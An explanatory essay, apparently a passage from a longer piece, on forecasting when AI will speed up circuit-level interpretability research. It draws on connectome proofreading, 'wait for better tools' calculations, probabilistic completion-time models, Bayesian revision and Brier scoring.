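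General-purpose AI models have been less useful here so far. Li and colleagues asked them whether two pieces belonged to the same neuron, a task where guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 73% on mouse tissue and 65% on fly tissue. Smaller open models scored near 50% without training, but 94% to 95% after training on more than half a million recorded expert decisions on data from four species. They reached about 90% at recognising merge errors. If a system with 95% accuracy had made FlyWire's three million edits, about 150,000 would have been wrong, and someone would still have had to look for them.

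Some gains are modest, such as the one-third cut in manual proofreading time that *Probe-EM* (2026) reports for its tracing system. The largest reported gain comes from PATHFINDER, Google's newest reconstruction system, which generates possible ways to assemble fragments and checks whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. On axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals) from mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as earlier systems. Its developers estimate that it would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates implied.

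Januszewski and Rieger provide a second way to estimate the remaining work. They added artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data, which reduced its errors by 4.4%, and they calculate that this would save 157 person-years of work on a mouse brain. If labour is proportional to errors, proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years, 1/28 of Wellcome's estimate. A thousand proofreaders could finish in under four years, rather than a hundred years.

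A forecaster who treated Wellcome's 100,000 person-years as fixed would therefore have been too pessimistic within three years. The newer figure is still uncertain because it extrapolates from a small piece of cortex to an entire brain, and merge errors generally take longer to fix than split errors. At the wages implied by Wellcome's figures, 3,600 person-years would cost $250 million to $750 million, probably still more than the imaging would cost. Januszewski and Rieger also say human checking remains the slowest step.

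E11 Bio hopes to avoid most of the corrections by making each neuron produce a random combination of proteins, which serves as a coloured label along the whole length of the cell. Software can then match two distant pieces of a neuron by label even if it loses the path between them. Eighteen proteins allow 262,144 combinations. Giving each neuron in a mouse brain a unique combination would take at least 27 proteins, and more in practice because the combinations are random. Nobody has completed a mouse connectome yet. In December 2024, Payne predicted that this approach could produce one within five years, whereas Wellcome's goal implies a date between 2033 and 2038.

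### How far circuits resemble brain maps

Suppose that after year 4, AI cuts the time the hypothetical team spends on each circuit from 40 hours to a few minutes, but each explanation then needs ten hours of correction. The work goes about four times faster, and the team finishes its 1,200 circuits after 6 years. A forecaster who looked only at the speed of the AI would have expected it to finish after 4.1 years. If a second improvement after year 5 cuts the correction to two hours, the team finishes after 5.2 years. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate both when machines will produce most of the explanations and when they will also make most of the corrections. The queue of unreviewed work at Mathlib suggests that the second date can come well after the first.

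The comparison has limits because a connectome records structure but does not explain function. Plaza notes in *Scaling Up the Connectome in the Adult Fly Brain* that a connectome does not necessarily show how strong a connection is, how quickly it acts, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Researchers studying how an electric fish learns to predict what it senses had to combine a connectome with other information to model the process. People who study an artificial neural network, by contrast, have its complete wiring from the start, with the exact strength and sign of every connection. The hundredfold gain in tracing neurons therefore came in a stage that circuit-level interpretability doesn't have, and it is weak evidence of how quickly AI will learn to explain what the wiring does.

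Corrections are also easier to learn in brain mapping than in interpretability. A proofreader can usually see in the images whether a membrane separates two pieces, although Huang and colleagues' reviewers could not decide some cases. Years of such decisions gave later systems hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from. Interpretability has no comparable record, so the time spent correcting explanations may fall more slowly than it has for brain maps.

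Interpretability researchers can test ideas about function much faster than neuroscientists can in a living brain, because they can intervene on a network and rerun it as often as they like.

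## Combining the estimates, choosing what to do by hand and revising

The earlier formula for the time left becomes a model of the whole task once it includes the checking. Suppose an invented team has *W* circuits left to explain and explains *r* a year by hand. The switch comes after *S* years, the speed-up is *k*, and people spend *V* years checking the results at the end. If the switch comes before the team would have finished by hand, then

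completion time = *S* + (*W* − *rS*) / (*kr*) + *V*

If the switch comes later or never, then

completion time = *W*/*r* + *V*

Here *rS* is the number of circuits the team explains before the switch, and *kr* is its yearly rate afterwards.

For example, if the team has 1,000 circuits to explain, can explain 50 a year by hand and needs one year for checking, the whole job takes 21 years by hand. If the switch comes after year 3, the team has explained 150 circuits and has 850 left. At 20 times the manual rate, those take 0.85 years, and the team finishes after about 4.9 years, including the checking. At 4.6 times the manual rate, the speed-up in the earlier example where AI sped up 80% of the hours, the remaining circuits take 3.7 years and the team finishes after about 7.7 years.

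The model treats the speed-up, *k*, as constant, but it varied in DNA sequencing, so a forecaster should set *k* to the average speed-up over all the remaining work. The model also puts all the checking at the end. A team that reviews explanations as they arrive can finish sooner if its reviewers keep up with the machine.

### A forecast with two peaks

The switch may never come. If the chance of that is 20% and *k* is 20, the mean completion time is

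0.8 × 4.85 + 0.2 × 21 = 8.1 years

But the team will finish either just before year 5 or in year 21, not near year 8. A manager who planned for year 8 will have kept people on for three years with nothing to do if the switch comes, and the team will still have about 600 circuits to explain in year 8 if it doesn't.

The median, 4.9 years, is misleading in a different way, because it would stay the same even if the chance of no switch doubled to 40%. No single number can describe a forecast with two peaks, so the forecaster should give both peaks: an 80% chance of finishing around year 5 and a 20% chance of finishing around year 21.

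Readers also confuse different summary statistics. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project had to correct newspapers that had compared the old most likely date from *AI 2027* with the group's new median. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* admits that the group had not reported the comparable figures very prominently. A forecaster can avoid this confusion by publishing the same statistics every time.

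### Drawing the inputs from distributions

Since nobody knows *S*, *k* or *V* exactly, a forecaster can assign each a probability distribution, draw one value of each at random, and calculate the completion time. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the team finishes by any given date. Epoch AI used this approach to estimate when AI training runs will stop getting longer. It sampled the trend in run length and the greatest length worth running, then calculated when the trend would reach that length. The median estimate was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

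The ranges should usually be wide. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution over dates. A forecaster who gives a narrow range is assuming that equally well-informed people almost never have a clearer view than the forecaster, when they do about half the time.

The following values are invented, but the speed-ups are based on the histories. A speed-up *k* of 4 would fit a method whose output people have to spend a long time correcting, and a *k* of 100 would fit one that improves as much as sequencing did.

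| Input | Possible values and their chances |
|---|---|
| Switch date, *S* | 2 years (30%), 4 years (30%), 8 years (20%), never (20%) |
| Speed-up, *k* | 4 (30%), 20 (40%), 100 (30%) |
| Checking time, *V* | 6 months (30%), 1 year (40%), 3 years (30%) |

With so few values, the forecaster can work through every combination instead of sampling:

| Time from now | Chance that the team has finished |
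|---|---|
| 4 years | 15% |
| 6 years | 36% |
| 8 years | 48% |
| 10 years | 67% |
| 15 years | 80% |
| 20 years | 80% |
| 23 years | 100% |

The chance does not rise between years 14 and 20, the gap between the two peaks. Neither the median (8.5 years) nor the mean (10.1 years) would help a planner who needs the explanations within six years, but the table shows that the chance of having them by then is about one in three.

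The forecaster can change one input at a time to see which matters most. If the team switches methods after year 4, the work then goes 20 times as fast and checking takes one year, the team finishes after 5.8 years.

| Input changed | Completion time |
|---|---|
| Switch after 2 years, or after 8 | 3.9 or 9.6 years |
| Speed-up of 100, or of 4 | 5.2 or 9.0 years |
| Six months of checking, or 3 years | 5.3 or 7.8 years |
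| No switch | 21 years |

Whether the switch comes at all matters most, followed by when it comes. When the speed-up, *k*, is 20, each year the switch is delayed adds 0.95 years to the completion date, and each extra year of checking adds a full year. Raising *k* from 20 to 100 saves less than eight months, but lowering it to 4 adds more than three years. Someone with limited time for research should therefore study how much correction the new method's output will need, since that determines whether *k* is nearer 4 or 20.

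The table of chances also assumes that the three inputs are independent, which they may not be. A method that skips circuits might be both very fast and very hard to check. With a speed-up of 100 and three years of checking, the team would finish after 7.2 years, later than with a speed-up of 20 and one year of checking. If the forecaster thinks faster methods tend to take longer to check, the simulation should sample speed-up and checking time jointly.

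### The case for waiting

Explaining circuits by hand may hardly affect the completion date. In the worked example with a switch after year 3 and a speed-up of 20, the team spends three years explaining its first 150 circuits. The new method would explain them in 3/20 of a year, or about eight weeks. A team that did nothing until the switch would therefore finish after 5 years instead of 4.85. If the new method could not build on the old results, both teams would finish at the same time.

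Several authors have calculated how long to wait for better tools. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered a calculation that would take *N* months on the best computer a fixed budget could buy. They assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone who waits *s* months, buys a computer and then starts will finish after

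*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months

Each further month of waiting shortens the run by about 1/26 of its length. A month's wait therefore saves two months on a 52-month run but only half a month on a 13-month run, so only the longer run finishes sooner by waiting. The best time to start is when the run would take 26 months, which is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. For example, a 41-month calculation should start after a year's wait, when it would take 26 months, and would finish about three months earlier than if it had started at once. The paper's example of a more relaxed plan is to spend two years at the beach before buying the computer.

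Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to spacecraft. A ship travelling at 150 kilometres a second would take 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, six light years away, and a faster ship would probably overtake it. Kennedy assumed that the speed people can achieve doubles every century. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the result that travellers would arrive soonest by leaving in about 635 years and travelling for 145.

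*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) found that record speeds have doubled about every 15 years since the first steam locomotive, much faster than Kennedy assumed. At that rate, waiting for a faster ship never brings an earlier arrival if the journey would take less than about 22 years at today's speeds. Epoch AI uses a similar calculation to set its limit on training runs. It estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times, so their combined efficiency doubles about every six months.

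| Job | Assumed doubling time | Longest job worth starting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Computer calculation, 1999 | 18 months | 26 months |
| Voyage to a star, Kennedy | 100 years | 144 years |
| Voyage to a star, Heller | 15 years | 22 years |
| Training an AI model | 6 months | 9 months |

These are calculations of what people should do, and people may act differently. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared Epoch AI's limits with real training runs. The runs were consistent with all but the shortest limit, but the data did not support the model's account of how developers choose how long to train.

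The calculations also assume that whoever starts early has to finish with the old tools. That is usually true of a ship, which can't change engines in flight, but a team can change methods halfway through its circuits. Starting early therefore never delays the team, so waiting saves labour but doesn't finish the work sooner. The calculations apply more directly to work that commits a team to the old method, such as building tools that only that method can use. If such a project would take *N* years, waiting finishes it sooner when *S* + *N*/*k* is less than *N*. With a switch after year 3 and a speed-up of 20, that means any project longer than about 3.2 years.

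They also assume smooth progress. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the computing version but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Heller points out that record speeds have jumped whenever a new technology arrived. A light sail that reached a fifth of the speed of light in 2040 would be about 150 years ahead of the trend.

Kennedy thought a breakthrough was too unlikely to justify waiting for one. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, he argued that growth combines progress in many related sectors, so one discovery is unlikely to change the overall rate much. This is a reasonable objection to waiting for an unknown engine, but it is weaker for interpretability, where people can already test the systems that might replace them. It is still a good reason to include in the forecast some chance that no switch happens.

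A reader of the website added that progress stops if everybody waits. In 1982 he had run a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and his three-year-old $400 computer could now do it in under two hours. But he would have learned nothing in 1982 without writing and testing the code, and computers would not have improved if nobody had bought the slow ones.

### What manual work can change

Manual work can also bring the switch forward or shorten the checking. In the example with a speed-up of 20, saving two months on either would bring the completion date forward more than explaining 150 circuits would. The choice therefore depends on whether three years of manual work can save those two months.

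It could do so by producing definitions. Before AI can find good explanations, someone has to say what counts as one, and that is hard to do without having tried to explain something. Buzzard had to choose which definitions to write while formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. He and his collaborators spent most of 2025 defining a space of automorphic forms (highly symmetric functions) and proving that it is finite-dimensional. He could have assumed this result, which dates from the 1960s, but he wanted some of the main objects to be in Mathlib. He put off other definitions that his project didn't need, because they would have been a huge distraction.

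He also spent time correcting an AI system's attempts at a definition. The mathematician Bin Dong asked him how to write reusable instructions that would let an AI do the correcting. Writing such instructions is the kind of manual work most likely to stay useful after the method is replaced, because the next system can use them too.

Manual work can also provide test cases. If the team explains 30 circuits by hand and keeps the answers private, it can test each new agent on them without the risk that the agent has memorised the answers. An agent that gets all 30 right probably makes mistakes on fewer than 10% of similar circuits, and reviewers could then check a sample of its work instead of all of it. At 50 circuits a year, explaining the 30 by hand would take about seven months.

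Trained reviewers may be the most valuable product of early work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two views of this work. If human and AI contributions simply add up, 150 circuits explained now are a small part of the total. If people mainly direct and judge the work of AI, their understanding multiplies its output. A team that learns to check explanations twice as fast cuts the checking time from a year to six months. That saving is over three times the gain from the 150 circuits.

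A commenter on the post expects general methods for overseeing AI to help more than expertise in any one subject, because everybody can use them. Another finds AI useful mainly on questions they can almost answer themselves, because they can quickly recognise a wrong answer. Current interpretability agents often give plausible explanations without testing them properly, so for now the second commenter's experience is probably the better guide to checking circuits.

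Jan Wehner's post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten areas of AI research from 1 to 10 on how readily AI could speed them up. Interpretability scores 7.6 for having short tasks and 7.9 for depending more on labour than on computing power, but only 3.9 for the quality of its feedback. The ratings are rough, since Wehner spent about a week on them and they are partly averages of AI models' answers. Wehner advises researchers to leave engineering-heavy work for later and to write benchmarks and detailed research proposals now.

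Marius Hobbhahn makes similar suggestions in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, including pipelines that let researchers plug in each new model as soon as it appears. He expects almost all of this preparation to become obsolete once AI systems are as good as top human researchers, but the aim is to gain a head start of at least a few months so that each AI system can help make the next one safer.

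Adopting a new method also takes time. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that integration delays and other difficulties could halve the benefit that safety work gets from two years with much more capable AI. These delays are part of *S*. A team that has already prepared its data, tools and review procedures should have a shorter delay.

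In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord describes a more general trade-off between working early and working late. Early research may address the wrong problem, or later tools may make the same work easy, so Ord thought that specific research could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much done early as done later. But choosing a direction, training people and attracting more of them are worth more when done early, as is some research that has to proceed in a long sequence of steps. At that time, surveyed experts' median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 to 2050. With a switch perhaps two to four years away, researchers can judge more easily what they will need, but the people they train have less time to use what they learn.

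### Insurance and deadlines

Manual work also insures against a switch that never comes. Suppose the team waits for three years, learns that there will be no new method, and only then starts work. It finishes after 24 years instead of 21. With a 20% chance of no switch, three years of manual work bring the mean completion time forward by

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.72 years

Five-sixths of this gain comes from the unlikely case in which the switch never happens, so eight weeks is the right figure only for a team that is sure the switch will happen.

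The insurance also means that preparation has to save more time to be worthwhile. Suppose the team spends one of the three years explaining 50 circuits and the other two on definitions, tests and training. The 100 missing circuits delay the team by five weeks if the switch comes and by two years if it never does. The mean delay is nearly six months, so to make up for it the preparation has to shorten the checking by at least that much or bring the switch forward by nearly eight months.

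But if people need the explanations within six years, finishing after 21 years is no better than finishing after 23. The team can meet the deadline only if it switches methods, and in that case the preparation has to save just five weeks. A team with a near deadline should therefore spend more time preparing for the new method, while a team without one has more reason to keep explaining circuits.

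The exception is when a partial set of circuits is useful. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among developing stronger models, safety research and customers. In the model, safety knowledge reduces every later risk, so gaining it earlier reduces more of the total risk. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It falls to 51% if the laboratory moves computing power from customers to safety research and uses relatively more of it early. These figures depend on assumed risks, and the drop reflects both the earlier timing and the additional safety research.

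If developers could use the first 150 circuit explanations to fix models already in use, producing them might be worth the labour even though it would barely change the completion date.

### Which observations should change the forecast

A forecaster should decide in advance which observations will change which input.

| Observation | Revision |
|---|---|
| A method designed by AI beats the team's own on prediction tasks it has not seen | Earlier *S* |
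| Agents improve on small test models but not on commercial ones | Later *S*, or a higher chance of no switch |
| The team uses the new method for most of its new circuits | *S* becomes a known date |
| The number of explanations that pass review per year rises or falls after the switch | Higher or lower *k* |
| More explanations fail review, or the review queue grows | Longer *V* and perhaps lower *k* |
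| Agents do well on the private test circuits | Shorter *V* |

The best indicators of *S* describe an obstacle precisely enough that anyone can see when AI has overcome it. Buzzard's two challenges were that precise, but Claude proved the theorem without fully meeting either, so the forecaster should also ask whether a new method could avoid the obstacle.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had devised training methods to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception. Their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This is reason to expect an earlier switch in research that a benchmark can score. It is much weaker evidence about explaining circuits, where scoring is the hard part. There may be an indirect effect, though, because *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automating empirical alignment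 research could help a great deal with automating the rest.

The speed-up is harder to observe. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of AI research report either no human baseline or one for only 8 or 40 hours of work, and that experiments comparing researchers with and without AI are very difficult to run accurately. Agents might also do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the most advanced systems. The team's own records are a better source. The team should divide the number of explanations that have passed review by all the hours people spent, including time on corrections. Counting every explanation produced would overstate *k*.

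### How far and how often to revise

Bayes' rule shows how much a single observation should change the forecast. In the example with several possible switch dates, the chance of a switch by year 4 is 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. Suppose the forecaster thinks an agent would pass a certain test this year with a probability of 50% if the switch will come by then and 10% if it won't. A pass multiplies the odds by five, to 15 to 2, which raises the chance from 60% to 88%. A failure lowers it from 60% to 45%. The forecaster should write down both probabilities before the test, because an unwelcome result is easy to dismiss afterwards.

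The absence of a switch is also evidence. If year 4 passes without one, the remaining possibilities are a switch after year 8 and no switch at all, each now with a 50% chance. The chance of finishing within the next ten years falls from 67% to 50%, even though the team has 200 fewer circuits left to explain.

More data can make a forecast less certain. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it expects a year of new data to reduce, on average, its uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive. But if the date seems to be moving later, the uncertainty may grow, because the possible dates spread over more years.

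Quarterly revision is probably often enough. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to revise its forecasts every quarter (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the three months before that update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's time horizon also nearly doubles in a quarter. A team that revised its plans only once a year could easily be working from a switch date wrong by more than a year. The team should also revise immediately if one of its listed indicators occurs, but otherwise leave the forecast alone between reviews.

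### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the team finishes in year 9. The forecast gave it a 36% chance of finishing within 6 years, 48% within 8 and 67% within 10. The score is

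(0.36² + 0.48² + 0.33²) / 3 = 0.16

A forecaster who was certain of year 21 would score 0.33, and one who was certain of year 5 would score 0.67.

One completion date is too little evidence to judge a forecaster, and it may be 20 years away. The team can learn much sooner from questions about the next quarter, such as whether an agent will explain at least 20 of the 30 private circuits correctly, or whether more than 100 explanations will be waiting for review on a given day. After a few dozen such questions, the forecaster can check whether events they gave about a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

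The forecaster should also score a plain extrapolation of the present method on the same questions. If the full model does no better over several quarters, the extrapolation should get more weight, at least for short-term predictions. Good short-term scores are not a reason to remove the switch from the long-term forecast, though, because a steady record can't rule out a later jump.
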